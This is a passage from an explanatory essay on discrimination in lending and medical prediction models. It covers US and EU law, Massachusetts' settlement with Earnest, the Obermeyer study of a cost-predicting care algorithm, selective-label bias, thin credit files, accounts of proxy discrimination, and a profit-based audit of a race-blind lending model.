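States have their own discrimination laws, and state courts do not have to follow the CFPB's view of a federal statute when they interpret those laws. In September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance saying they would keep enforcing civil rights protections in fields including lending and health care, according to the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA, 2026).

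Lenders have begun to challenge the rules in court. Lee (2026), in *MBA files lawsuit to halt New Jersey's disparate-impact rules*, reports that the Mortgage Bankers Association sued that month to block New Jersey's disparate-impact rule, which the association's lawyers call the most aggressive in the country. The association's argument resembles the CFPB's. Romero (2026), in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*, reports that the association claims the rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices, which federal law forbids.

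Massachusetts had already applied state law to a lender's models. In July 2025, the student loan company Earnest Operations agreed to pay the state $2.5 million. *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2025) lists the state's allegations.

Earnest used models to decide who qualified for a loan and on what terms. The state alleged that the company had never tested the models for disparate impact and had trained them on employees' arbitrary, discretionary decisions. A model trained on such decisions, rather than on repayment records, learns the employees' preferences, including any prejudices.

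One model also used the Cohort Default Rate, the average rate at which a school's former students default on their loans. An applicant could lose points because other people from the same college had defaulted. According to the state, this variable affected both approvals and terms for one product, and was more likely to penalise Black and Hispanic applicants than white ones. The announcement does not include how much the variable improved the model's predictions, so it is unclear whether Earnest could have justified using it under the second step of the test.

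Other allegations had little to do with machine learning. The state alleged that a "Knockout Rule" automatically refused applicants because of their immigration status, that employees assessed some loans arbitrarily, and that the company had no adequate fair lending policies. The company also allegedly sent refused applicants inaccurate adverse action notices, which kept them from understanding their own creditworthiness.

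Besides paying, Earnest agreed to stop using the default-rate variable and the immigration rule, set up a detailed governance system for its models with written policies, and report regularly to the Attorney General. The parties settled through an assurance of discontinuance, a formal commitment filed in court, so no judge decided whether the allegations were true.

Colorado's legislators went further and passed a law specifically about AI. The 2024 version required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination in important decisions, including those about loans and health care. Deployers would also have had to assess their systems' impact every year. After businesses complained about the burden, the legislature voted in 2025 to postpone the start from February to June 30, 2026 to allow time for revisions. The 2024 text is a useful example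 of a duty of care, but it may not reflect what Colorado lenders must do now.

### The case for using unfair-practices law

The Massachusetts case relied partly on a broader kind of law, one that forbids unfair business practices in general. The federal government and many states have such laws. Under the federal test, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, and if benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh the injury.

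This test suits predictive models in several ways. A regulator does not have to prove a motive. Because likely injury is enough, it can also act before anyone has measured a disparity if a lender releases an untested model. An applicant can hardly avoid an injury from a model she cannot inspect, and she does not have to belong to a protected group. If a coding error makes a lender refuse everyone who recently changed jobs, those applicants may have no remedy under discrimination law, but the practice could still be unfair.

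A federal court in Texas ruled in 2023 that the CFPB had exceeded its powers when it told its examiners to treat discrimination as an unfair practice. State officials have more freedom to do this under their own statutes. Lenders can also object that the "unfair" standard leaves it unclear how much testing is enough. Consumers cannot sue under the federal provisions, so they depend on officials who are willing to act.

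Weighing harms against benefits, as unfair-practices law does, also raises a moral problem. Suppose a model wrongly refuses a few hundred Black applicants but makes loans slightly cheaper for a million other people. A regulator who only added up the money might call that fair. Discrimination law is meant to prevent this kind of trade, in which a small group is harmed so that everyone else benefits. Unfair-practices law therefore works best as a supplement to discrimination law, for cases such as untested models, where proof of discrimination would come too late.

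### Decision tools in American hospitals

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act of 2010 forbids discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. It applies to nearly every American hospital, since hospitals receive Medicare and Medicaid payments.

In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) applied this prohibition to hospitals' use of "patient care decision support tools", which include paper flowcharts as well as AI models. Its regulation, 45 CFR 92.210, also requires hospitals to make "reasonable efforts" both to identify tools whose inputs measure race, sex or another protected characteristic and to mitigate the risk of discrimination from each one. HHS gave hospitals until May 2025 to meet these additional requirements.

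HHS explained that in judging what is reasonable, it would consider a hospital's size and resources, whether staff used the tool as its developer intended, what the developer had disclosed about possible bias, and whether the hospital had a process for evaluating tools. A large teaching hospital might have to test a model on its own patients, while a small rural clinic might do enough by asking the developer for results by race and sex.

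The duty to identify tools depends on a tool's inputs rather than its errors, which leaves a gap. A formula that adjusts a test result for race clearly falls under the duty. A chest X-ray model that receives only the image may have no input that measures sex, even if it misses more cancers in women. The general prohibition still applies to a hospital that uses the model, but the duty to identify it may not.

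By late 2026 the federal government had also become less willing to treat unequal effects as discrimination. KFF's *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes a final rule eliminating the disparate impact standard under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which bans racial discrimination in federally funded programmes. The Supreme Court had ruled in 2001 that private individuals could not sue over unintended effects under Title VI, which left enforcement to federal agencies. Once HHS dropped the standard, nobody could enforce it against hospitals on patients' behalf under that law.

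The reasonable-efforts duties come from section 1557, so the reasoning behind the Title VI change does not directly invalidate them. But section 1557 takes its ban on racial discrimination, and the procedures for enforcing it, from Title VI, and the same department investigates complaints under both. Even with the regulation in force, the federal government seems unlikely to act vigorously against a hospital over an unintended racial disparity.

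Patients who sue on their own behalf also face uncertainty. Section 1557 takes its protection for disabled people from the Rehabilitation Act, and the CFPB notes that lower courts disagree about whether that Act covers indirect discrimination.

### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets its strictest requirements for systems it classes as high-risk, and a system can enter that class in two ways. One is through Annex III, which lists sensitive uses, including assessing a person's creditworthiness. Legislators included credit scoring because it affects access to housing, electricity and other essentials, and because it can perpetuate old patterns of discrimination. Software that only detects financial fraud is exempt.

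Diagnostic software usually qualifies as high-risk through product safety law. An AI system is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and device law requires an independent body to assess it before sale. European device rules require this assessment for most software that informs a diagnosis, so a typical chest X-ray model is high-risk.

The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act in force since July 2026, postponed these duties. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, which include credit scoring and prioritising emergency patients, and from August 2, 2028 to medical devices and other regulated products. A system already on the market when its date arrives is generally exempt until its design changes significantly, although public authorities that use such systems have a separate, later deadline.

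Developers have most of the legal duties. They must use training data that represent the people the system will be used on, and check those data for biases that could endanger health or lead to discrimination. For example, a developer that trained an X-ray model mostly on images of men would have to identify the imbalance and address it before selling the product.

Deployers must follow the developer's instructions and assign supervision to people with the necessary training and authority. Deployers that control the input data must ensure it is relevant and sufficiently representative. They must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend its use and tell the developer if they find a serious risk. Banks can meet some of these duties through the controls that financial law already requires.

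Before using a credit-scoring system, a lender must assess its effect on fundamental rights, including which groups it could harm, how people will supervise it and what the lender will do if something goes wrong. Most hospitals do not have this duty. The Act limits it to systems on the Annex III list, so it does not cover a diagnostic model that is high-risk only because it is a medical device. Device law requires the manufacturer to show that its product is safe and performs as intended, but this does not establish whether a particular hospital's use of it will disadvantage some patients.

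European discrimination law already applies, and the AI Act does not replace it. Directives on race and sex forbid indirect discrimination in access to goods and services, unless the institution has a legitimate aim and its means are appropriate and necessary. EU law does not provide equally broad protection outside employment for age, religion or disability, but the laws of many member states do.

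### Motives, results and careful procedure

None of these laws requires equal results. Even under the American three-step test, a lender whose model produces a disparity only has to justify the model. The third step, like Thomsen's account of harm, depends on whether a better alternative was available. The test therefore prohibits avoidable disadvantage, and it becomes stricter as developers get better at finding alternatives.

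Liability under Regulation B now depends mainly on the lender's motives. This covers deliberately treating people as less important, but not indifference to them, which Eidelson also counts as disrespect. Deliberate use of a proxy is also the easiest part of the problem to avoid, because a lender can train a model on thousands of inputs without needing to choose any of them for its connection with race.

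The AI Act and the American hospital regulation rely more on careful procedure. They come closest to Moreau's view of indirect discrimination as a form of negligence, because an institution can fail in its duty by not looking for a problem. Procedure is useful in medicine because a hospital may be unable to eliminate a disparity but can always check whether one exists. It can also become a formality, since a hospital might document its efforts thoroughly and keep using a model that misses more cancers in women than in men. If the model missed a woman's cancer, her own claim would fall mainly under negligence and product liability law.

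Hellman's concern about compounding injustice plays little part in any of these regimes. If Darnell's low income makes him a bad risk, the three-step test lets a lender refuse him unless another model would serve the lender's purpose about as well. The reason his income is low does not matter. Special purpose credit programmes came closer to her view, since a lender could use them to help groups that had suffered discrimination. Commercial lenders could once design such a programme for Black borrowers, but the 2026 rule forbids it.

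## Choosing what the model predicts and the records it learns from

Before a developer can train a model, someone has to choose the outcome it will predict (its target) and the past cases it will learn from. Either choice can disadvantage a group, even if the developer makes no mistake afterwards.

### Default, profit and disease as targets

Lenders can't observe creditworthiness directly, so they have to predict something they can count. US credit scores usually predict serious default within 24 months. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, define serious default as three consecutive monthly payments below the minimum due. A borrower who misses two payments and then catches up therefore counts as a success, as does one who pays for two years and defaults in the third.

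A lender could predict profit instead of default. Suppose two people each want to borrow $10,000. The first has a 2% chance of default and would pay $500 in interest, while the second has a 10% chance and would pay $1,200. If the lender loses 40% of the loan in a default and has other costs of $300 per loan, it expects to make $500 − $80 − $300 = $120 on the first loan and $1,200 − $400 − $300 = $500 on the second. Ranking applicants by expected profit would therefore put the second borrower first, despite the higher risk of default. A profit target may get some disadvantaged applicants approved, but it also favours people who accept a high rate because nobody else has offered them a loan.

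In diagnosis, the easiest target to obtain is often the doctor's report, because hospitals hold large numbers of X-rays that radiologists have already reported on. A model trained on those reports learns to imitate radiologists, much as Earnest's models allegedly learned from its employees' decisions. If radiologists overlook more tumours in women, the model will learn to call those images normal, and testing it against the same reports will score its misses as correct. Whether disease was later confirmed, for example by a biopsy, is closer to what the patient needs to know, but hospitals have that information for far fewer patients.

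### The software that predicted cost instead of illness

The best-known case of a badly chosen target comes from American health care. In 2019, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined commercial software that helped hospitals decide which patients to enrol in a programme of extra care, with dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The software did not diagnose anyone. By industry estimates, such tools were applied to about 200 million Americans a year.

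The software used a patient's insurance claims from one year, including diagnoses, drugs and costs but not race, to predict their total medical costs the next year. The hospital automatically identified patients with the top 3% of scores for the programme and asked family doctors to consider the others in the top 45%.

The researchers compared the scores and later health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large teaching hospital, and found that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes, anaemia and kidney failure, so the gap did not come only from the way doctors record diagnoses.

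The software predicted cost well. Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same, $5,147 and $4,995 at the median score. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so the scores underestimated how ill Black patients were. Because all the patients had insurance, Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other causes for the difference in cost, such as difficulty getting transport or time off work, distrust of doctors, and doctors' own bias.

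To estimate how much this mattered, the researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of automatically selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation swapped patients one by one and did not produce a model a hospital could use, so the researchers also trained three models of their own that differed only in the target they predicted.

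| Target | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients and found more of the illness, but captured less of the future cost. Doctors did little to correct the original scores. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores.

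The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the result. It then worked with the researchers to test a target that combined health with cost, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients at the same score by 84%. This reduction comes from a trial on the manufacturer's data and leaves about a sixth of the excess in place, although Chakradeo and colleagues write that revising the algorithm successfully addressed the disparity.

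The paper did not name the product, but New York's financial and health regulators soon did. On October 25, 2019, they told UnitedHealth to prove that its algorithm was not racially biased or stop using it, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *New York investigates UnitedHealth algorithm after racial bias claims*. In their letter, quoted in FOX 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*, the regulators identified the software as Impact Pro and called the results unlawful "whether intentional or not".

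Researchers have since used the case to look for better ways to check a target. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* points out that a conventional check would have approved cost as a target, because it is easy to measure and reliably predicts the use of care. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method for comparing possible targets using a sample of only 1,024 patients, so a developer could run it before building the full model. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* studies the choice of inputs in the same programme. The choice matters because some inputs, such as how often a patient sees a specialist, may predict cost partly by measuring access to care.

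### Outcomes that nobody recorded

Even with a sensible target, a developer can learn only from recorded outcomes, and these are missing for refused applicants and untested patients. Computer scientists call this the selective labels problem. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes outcomes that exist but are hidden, such as an untested patient's cancer, from outcomes that never occur, such as repayment of a refused loan. The lender can still compare approval rates between groups, but it has to estimate how many refused applicants would have repaid.

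Blattner and Nelson tried two ways of estimating this for US mortgages. First, they looked at whether refused applicants fell behind on credit cards, car loans and other debts over the next 24 months. Second, they used the fact that banks lend more just before regulators examine how well they serve their communities. If a bank makes ten extra loans at such a time and three default, the default rate among borrowers it would normally have refused is about 30%. With the second method, they estimated that borrowers on the edge of approval defaulted at similar rates, 6.9% for minority borrowers and 6.3% for others. If lenders had held minority applicants to a stricter standard, the minority borrowers who only just passed should have defaulted less often than the others who only just passed.

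In medicine, many developers count untested patients as healthy. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (Chang, Sjoding and Wiens, 2022) explains how this can go wrong when doctors test one group less than another at the same level of risk. The paper cites research showing lower rates of colon cancer screening for Black patients and bias in heart examinations for women.

Suppose two groups of 1,000 patients are equally likely to have a disease, the test is always right, and doctors test group B half as often as group A.

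| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who have the disease | 100 | 100 |
| Patients tested | 500 | 250 |
| Cases found | 90 | 60 |
| Apparent rate if untested patients count as healthy | 9% | 6% |
| Apparent rate among tested patients only | 18% | 24% |

The true disease rate is 10% in both groups. If the developer counts untested patients as healthy, group B's rate looks a third lower than group A's, because doctors missed 40 cases in group B and only 10 in group A. Leaving out the untested patients makes group B's rate look higher than group A's, because doctors tested only the more obvious cases in group B.

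Whether the model then treats the groups differently depends on its inputs. Chang and colleagues prove that undertesting creates no gap in performance if the groups have the same mix of inputs and the same inputs indicate the same risk in both. Because the model cannot tell the groups apart, in the example it would learn an average rate of 7.5% and underestimate everyone's risk equally. Chang and colleagues think such similarity is unlikely in practice. Women having a heart attack, for instance, may have different symptoms from men. If doctors seldom test women with those symptoms, the model can learn that the symptoms are harmless, and doctors who rely on its scores will test these women even less.

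Training only on tested patients can also distort a model's predictions. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) studies models that predict heart attacks and related conditions from an ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity. Doctors may order further tests for a patient with a normal ECG only if the patient looks very ill. Among tested patients, a normal ECG can then look like a sign of danger, although it is not one among the patients whom doctors sent home.

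To detect undertesting, researchers have to compare patients with similar needs. Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues (2024), in *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias*, matched Black and white emergency patients on age, sex, main complaint and staff-assigned urgency. But staff may have misjudged the urgency, and matching on it would then hide some of the undertesting.

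In *Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models*, Benitez-Aurioles, Silva and colleagues (2026) try to correct for unequal testing by estimating how many diagnoses a group would have had if doctors had tested it more often. In simulations, an uncorrected model predicted too few cases in the underdiagnosed group, where 1.34 cases occurred for every one predicted. The correction reduced this to 1.02. Researchers know who is ill in a simulation, but a hospital would have to rely on assumptions about its untested patients or test some of them.

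### Thin credit files and noisy scores

Lenders know less about applicants who have borrowed less. A credit file with only one or two accounts, or a short history, is called thin. *Presumption of Creditworthiness* puts the number of American adults without a credit score at over 32 million, including more than a quarter of Black and Latino adults. Lenders traditionally treat them much like people with bad records. They need credit to build a score, but they usually can't get credit without a score unless they can pay a deposit or a relative can add them to an account.

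Blattner and Nelson used credit records from 2009 to 2017 to measure how thin files affect accuracy. They measured accuracy by the area under the curve, which is the chance that a score ranks a random person who defaults as riskier than a random person who repays. This chance was 7% lower for minority mortgage applicants than for others, and 9% lower for applicants in the bottom quarter of incomes. It was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14.

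Blattner and Nelson tried to narrow the gaps by training separate models for each group and, in another trial, by giving minority applicants more weight in training, but neither made much difference. Differences in credit files, such as past defaults, fewer accounts and fewer types of loan, explained about half of the gap. The rest may partly reflect less stable incomes, which make a first default harder to predict.

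A noisy score can lead a lender to refuse a good borrower even if the score is right on average. In Blattner and Nelson's model, a sensible lender combines the score with what it knows about applicants generally. With a single score, the estimate is

$$x = \frac{h\,s + h_0\,\mu}{h + h_0}$$

where s is the applicant's score, μ is the average for the applicant's group, h is the precision of the score (one divided by the variance of its noise), and h₀ is one divided by the variance of true creditworthiness in the group. Suppose higher numbers are safer, the average is 50 and the lender approves anyone it estimates at 60 or more. An applicant scores 70. If h is three times h₀, the estimate is 65 and the lender approves the loan. If the noise has twice the standard deviation, h falls to a quarter of its former value, the estimate drops to 58.6, and the lender refuses. Noise also raises the estimates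 of people with very low scores, but usually not by enough to get them a loan.

Blattner and Nelson estimate that the standard deviation of the noise in scores was 2.2 times as high for minority applicants. In their model, making scores equally precise would raise minority approvals by eight percentage points and close about half of the approval gap. Nearly half of the gain would come from lenders refusing fewer people whom a fully informed lender would have approved. Approvals of low-income applicants would rise by only 0.8 points, partly because better information would also identify people whom lenders had approved by mistake.

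### Risk limits and equally good borrowers

Banks can make different decisions about two groups of borrowers that are equally profitable on average, because banks also limit their exposure to large losses. *Escaping the Subprime Trap in Algorithmic Lending* (Bouyamourn and Tolbert, 2025) models a common rule, value at risk, which requires the chance of losing more than a set amount to stay below a set level, often 1% or 5%.

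Suppose a bank expects to make $5 million from lending to a minority group, and its rule allows at most a 5% chance of losing more than $10 million. If profits follow a normal distribution, the rule permits the lending if their standard deviation is at most about $9.1 million. The true standard deviation is $8 million, so the rule would permit the lending. But the bank has little data on the group and believes the standard deviation is $12 million. It therefore calculates about an 11% chance of losing more than $10 million, and refuses to lend.

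The mistake can last indefinitely, because the bank would discover the true figure only by lending. Meanwhile, a subprime lender serves the group at higher interest rates, which give it more protection against losses. Bouyamourn and Tolbert cite research on US mortgages finding that Black and Hispanic borrowers were concentrated at high-risk lenders even when their credit records were good.

Their remedy is a temporary subsidy or guarantee. In the example, about $4.7 million would bring the bank within its limit. As repayments came in, the bank would lower its estimate of the risk until it no longer needed support.

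The argument is theoretical. It assumes that a bank starts with a mistaken belief about one group and makes decisions about whole groups. US lenders are not allowed to decide openly by race, but they could make the same mistake about people with thin credit files, among whom minority applicants are overrepresented.

### Whether accuracy is a defence

A developer can defend a model with unequal results by arguing that its predictions are accurate and that the injustice lies in employers' decisions or unequal access to doctors. On this view, distorting the predictions would fix neither problem.

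The hospital case shows the weakness of this defence. The software predicted cost accurately, but the programme was meant to help people with complex health needs. The developer's choice to treat cost as a measure of need was not absurd, because hospitals also wanted the programme to save money and the whole industry predicted cost. But a model that predicted illness could have used the same kinds of records and would have selected far more Black patients. Although the developer did not cause the unequal access to care, it was responsible for treating low spending as a sign of good health.

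This reply is weaker against a lender, which has a legitimate interest in whether borrowers repay. Defining default over three years instead of two would not remove the effect of low wages. An applicant such as Darnell could still complain that the lender compounds an injustice, but not that it predicted the wrong thing.

Even so, a lender can make only a limited claim to accuracy, because its scores are least reliable for people with little credit history and it cannot check them on people it refused. *Presumption of Creditworthiness* argues that people without scores often have to accept loans on onerous terms, which make default more likely, and that these defaults then appear to confirm that the borrowers were bad risks. It calls the measurement of creditworthiness a policy choice and proposes that lenders presume first-time borrowers creditworthy. This would help the many who would repay,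 but some would default, and lenders would probably pass those losses on to other borrowers.

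## Deciding whether race, sex and their proxies may enter the model

Once a developer has chosen what to predict and which records to learn from, someone has to decide which facts about a person the model may use. US lenders leave out race and sex, while US hospitals have long entered both into the equations that estimate how well a patient's kidneys or lungs work.

### The case for leaving them out

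Coots and colleagues call a ban on considering race or sex a natural response to the discretion that loan officers once had. Much of the reasoning also applies to models. An explicit surcharge for women would demean them in Hellman's sense, whatever its statistical basis. An applicant cannot change her race the way she can pay off a debt. The ban is also easy to enforce, because an examiner only has to read the list of inputs.

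Lenders may not lose much accuracy by leaving out race and sex. Coots and colleagues trained two models of default on the same loans, one with estimates of each borrower's race and sex and one without. The area under the curve, which measures how well a model ranks borrowers by risk, was 0.667 with those estimates and 0.665 without them.

A list of inputs shows which traits the developer left out, but not whether leaving them out changed the model's decisions. Housing segregation has made postcodes informative about race, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, so a model that uses postcodes may refuse loans to many of the same people as a model that uses race. Banning every input correlated with race is unworkable, because in the United States that would also exclude income and credit history. The lender therefore needs some way to tell a proxy from an ordinary predictor.

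### When a correlated input counts as a proxy

*What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) surveyed the definitions in use and concluded that the term covers a cluster of related concerns and has no single clear meaning. The encyclopedia describes four accounts that disagree about familiar inputs.

On the statistical account, an input is a proxy for sex if it closely matches who is a woman, but it is unclear what counts as a close match. Nearly all graduates of women's colleges are women, but most women did not attend one. Almost all veterans were men in 1979, when the US Supreme Court declined to treat veteran status as a proxy for sex, partly because non-veterans included men too.

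On the information account, an input is a proxy if it predicts the outcome only because it is correlated with the protected characteristic. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) sets out a causal version, which the law professors Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz defend. They ask whether the input is predictive because the characteristic is causally linked to the outcome, perhaps through something the developer cannot measure.

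On the historical account, an input is a proxy if past injustice is the reason it correlates with race or sex. On the intention account, an input becomes a proxy when someone uses it to select people by race or sex.

| Account | First name | Postcode | A school's default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical | Close match for sex, looser for race | Close match in segregated cities | Loose match |
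| Information | Yes, if a name has no other bearing on repayment | No, because it also reflects wealth and income | No, if it also reflects what graduates earn |
| Historical | Doubtful | Yes, because of housing discrimination | Yes, so far as past injustice shaped who attends which school |
| Intention | Only if chosen to select by race or sex | Only if chosen to select by race or sex | Only if chosen to select by race or sex |

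Earnest agreed to stop using the school's default rate as a variable. Massachusetts objected to the variable's effect on Black and Hispanic applicants, so it did not need to settle whether the variable was a proxy. The definition of a proxy matters much more under the 2026 version of Regulation B. The regulation follows the intention account, so a lender that adopted the variable only because it predicted default would not be liable.

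None of the accounts gives lenders a satisfactory rule. The information account allows postcodes, which most people regard as the standard example of a proxy. The historical account rules them out, but it would also rule out income wherever job discrimination has lowered wages, and a lender can hardly ignore income. The historical account works better as a reason to look closely at an input than as a reason to ban it.

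### Causal tests and the nature of race

Some computer scientists hope to avoid this vagueness by testing what happens to a decision when someone changes the suspect input. In *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (2017), the developer first decides which inputs to label as proxies. A model shows no proxy discrimination through a proxy P if, for any two values p and p′,

$$\Pr(R \mid do(P=p)) = \Pr(R \mid do(P=p'))$$

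Here R is the model's score, and "do" means setting the value deliberately instead of observing it. An auditor could test for discrimination through names by changing only the names on a thousand applications and checking whether the scores change.

Researchers have long tested employers this way. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) describes a well-known experiment that randomly assigned Black-sounding or white-sounding names to job applications. Applications with white-sounding names received 50% more calls for interviews. The Supreme Court endorsed similar reasoning in a 2020 employment case, telling courts to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes".

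Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, argue that no one can change the effects of race or sex one at a time. They discuss graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, when the university accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female ones. The gap arose because women applied more often to departments that were harder to enter, and it disappeared within departments. A causal analyst draws one arrow from sex to admission and another from sex to choice of department, and treats only the first as discrimination. This assumes modularity, meaning that one arrow can change while everything else, including what sex means socially, stays the same.

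Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that the association between men and mathematics is part of what sex is as a social category, just as the pope's role in the Church is part of what makes Catholicism what it is, not an effect of it. They also imagine a university that rejects people with attached earlobes. This would be irrational and perhaps unkind, but it would lack the special wrong of sex discrimination, because society does not otherwise treat people differently according to their earlobes. The causal analyst treats the social pattern that makes sex discrimination serious as an indirect effect and sets it aside.

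The same argument applies to postcodes. If living in a segregated neighbourhood is part of what being Black means in America, comparing Black and white applicants from the same postcode removes some of what the comparison was meant to test. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann say we still need a moral theory to decide whether a particular use of postcodes is wrong. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, had already argued that calling an act discriminatory both describes and evaluates it.

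Defenders of causal tests accept that race is a social category. Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, proposes that researchers manipulate signals of race, such as a name, rather than race itself. Mossé and colleagues prefer to keep race as a cause. They give the example of a bird trained to peck at anything red. If it pecks at a crimson object, both the crimson and the redness explain the pecking, because crimson is a way of being red. In their model, race is likewise a summary of more detailed natural and social facts about a person. Race causes a refusal if changing the person's race, by changing some of those facts, would change the decision.

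Researchers who use this model must state which facts they count as part of race, and others can then challenge their choices. One researcher might include a postcode, while another might treat it as a separate fact. Both sides of the dispute therefore need a moral judgment that no test can supply, although Mossé and colleagues offer a way to make that judgment explicit.

If a lender's model does not use race as an input, changing an applicant's race while holding every input fixed cannot change her score. Coots and colleagues note that an audit that adjusts for all of the lender's variables would correctly find no effect of race. A model that excludes race and sex will therefore pass such an audit even if it systematically misjudges Black applicants or women.

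### A profit test of a blind lending model

Coots and colleagues therefore compared profits. Their audit, *A Profit-Based Measure of Lending Discrimination* (also December 2025), covers 79,251 three-year loans that the platform made in 2019. The researchers had each borrower's monthly repayments and every input to the platform's risk model. They also had a second dataset of 125,345 applications from 2021 to 2023, which included refused applications. Race and sex were estimated from names and addresses, so the researchers counted each loan towards a group in proportion to the probability that the borrower belonged to it.

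The test comes from the economist Gary Becker. A lender that judges risk correctly charges riskier borrowers just enough extra to cover the added losses on their loans, so every group's loans should be about equally profitable. If one group's loans earn more, the lender has overcharged that group for its risk. Coots and colleagues measured profit by the internal rate of return, the annual rate at which the repayments are worth the sum lent. A $1,000 loan repaid with $1,083 a year later earns 8.3%.

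Comparing default rates can mislead. Suppose a lender knows everyone's risk exactly and refuses anyone at 10% or above. If most approved women have a 3% risk and most approved men an 8% risk, the men will default far more often, although the lender held both to the same standard. Economists call this the problem of inframarginality, because the averages include many people far from the cut-off. Comparing profits avoids much of the problem, because the interest rate should already account for each borrower's risk.

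Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7% a year, compared with between 8.3% and 8.8% for loans to white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Loans to women returned 9.1%, compared with 8.3% for loans to men. Under the blind model, Black borrowers therefore paid less than their risk warranted, and women paid more.

Coots and colleagues found evidence against two other explanations for the lower profits from Black borrowers and men. The platform deliberately seeks higher returns on riskier loans, so it might have earned less from these groups because they were safer, but they were among the groups with the highest target returns and the largest losses. They might also have been better at shopping around and accepted only cheap offers, but the gaps remained when the researchers estimated what would have happened if every approved applicant had taken the loan they first requested.

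The most likely cause is miscalibration, a mismatch between predicted and actual default rates. The platform withheld its risk score, so the researchers trained a substitute on the same inputs, without race or sex. The substitute was accurate for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers and for men, but it underestimated the risk of Black borrowers and slightly overestimated the risk of women. The platform's actual interest rates showed the same pattern. Among people charged the same rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women defaulted less often than men.

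Nobody knows why the inputs missed these differences. One possibility is that groups differ in how much help they can get from family and friends in a bad month, which a credit file does not record. When the researchers added estimated race and sex to their model, its predictions matched actual default rates in every group. They also calculated how lending would change:

| Group | Change in approval rate | Change in average annual percentage rate |
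|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | Down 3 points | Up 0.8 points |
| Other racial and ethnic groups | Up 1 point | Little change |
| Men | Down 0.5 points | Up 0.3 points |
| Women | Up 1.5 points | Little change |

US law would not allow a lender to use that model. The test is also limited to pricing, so a lender that rejected Black applicants at random but priced its remaining loans fairly would pass. The estimates of race misclassify some people, which may make the gaps look smaller than they are. The audit covers a single lender, although Coots and colleagues cite other research in which credit scores underestimated risk for Black borrowers and, in subprime lending, overestimated it for women.

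The two errors raise different moral questions. Women were paying for a risk they did not pose, and including sex in the model would correct this. Including race would make loans more expensive and harder to get for Black applicants. If their additional risk comes from having less family wealth to fall back on because of past discrimination, the correction would compound an injustice in Hellman's sense. But an underpriced loan does not help a borrower who then defaults on it. Someone could consistently support using sex and oppose using race, but US law bans both.

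Coots and colleagues thought that a pricing gap that disadvantages women and is unrelated to risk could count as disparate impact. Since July 2026, Regulation B has no longer recognised disparate-impact claims without evidence of intent, and lenders still may not use sex to close the gap.

### Race in kidney equations

American hospitals have more freedom, because the federal regulation on patient care decision tools does not forbid using race or sex. Doctors seldom object to sex as an input. Race is more controversial, and kidney medicine has largely stopped using it.

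Doctors usually estimate kidney function from creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove from the blood. According to HCPLive's *Rewriting race based eGFR equation changed kidney transplant access*, studies had found higher creatinine levels among people who identified as Black, so before 2021 laboratories typically reported one estimate for Black patients and another for everyone else. This adjustment for race made a Black patient's kidneys look healthier than those of a patient of another race with the same age, sex and creatinine.

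Adjusting estimates of kidney function for race could delay a Black patient's transplant. *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease* explains that patients start to build up waiting time once their estimated function falls to about 20. If the adjustment adds 15%, a white patient with an estimate of 18 can join the list, while a Black patient with the same blood result gets an estimate of 20.7 and has to wait until the disease is worse.

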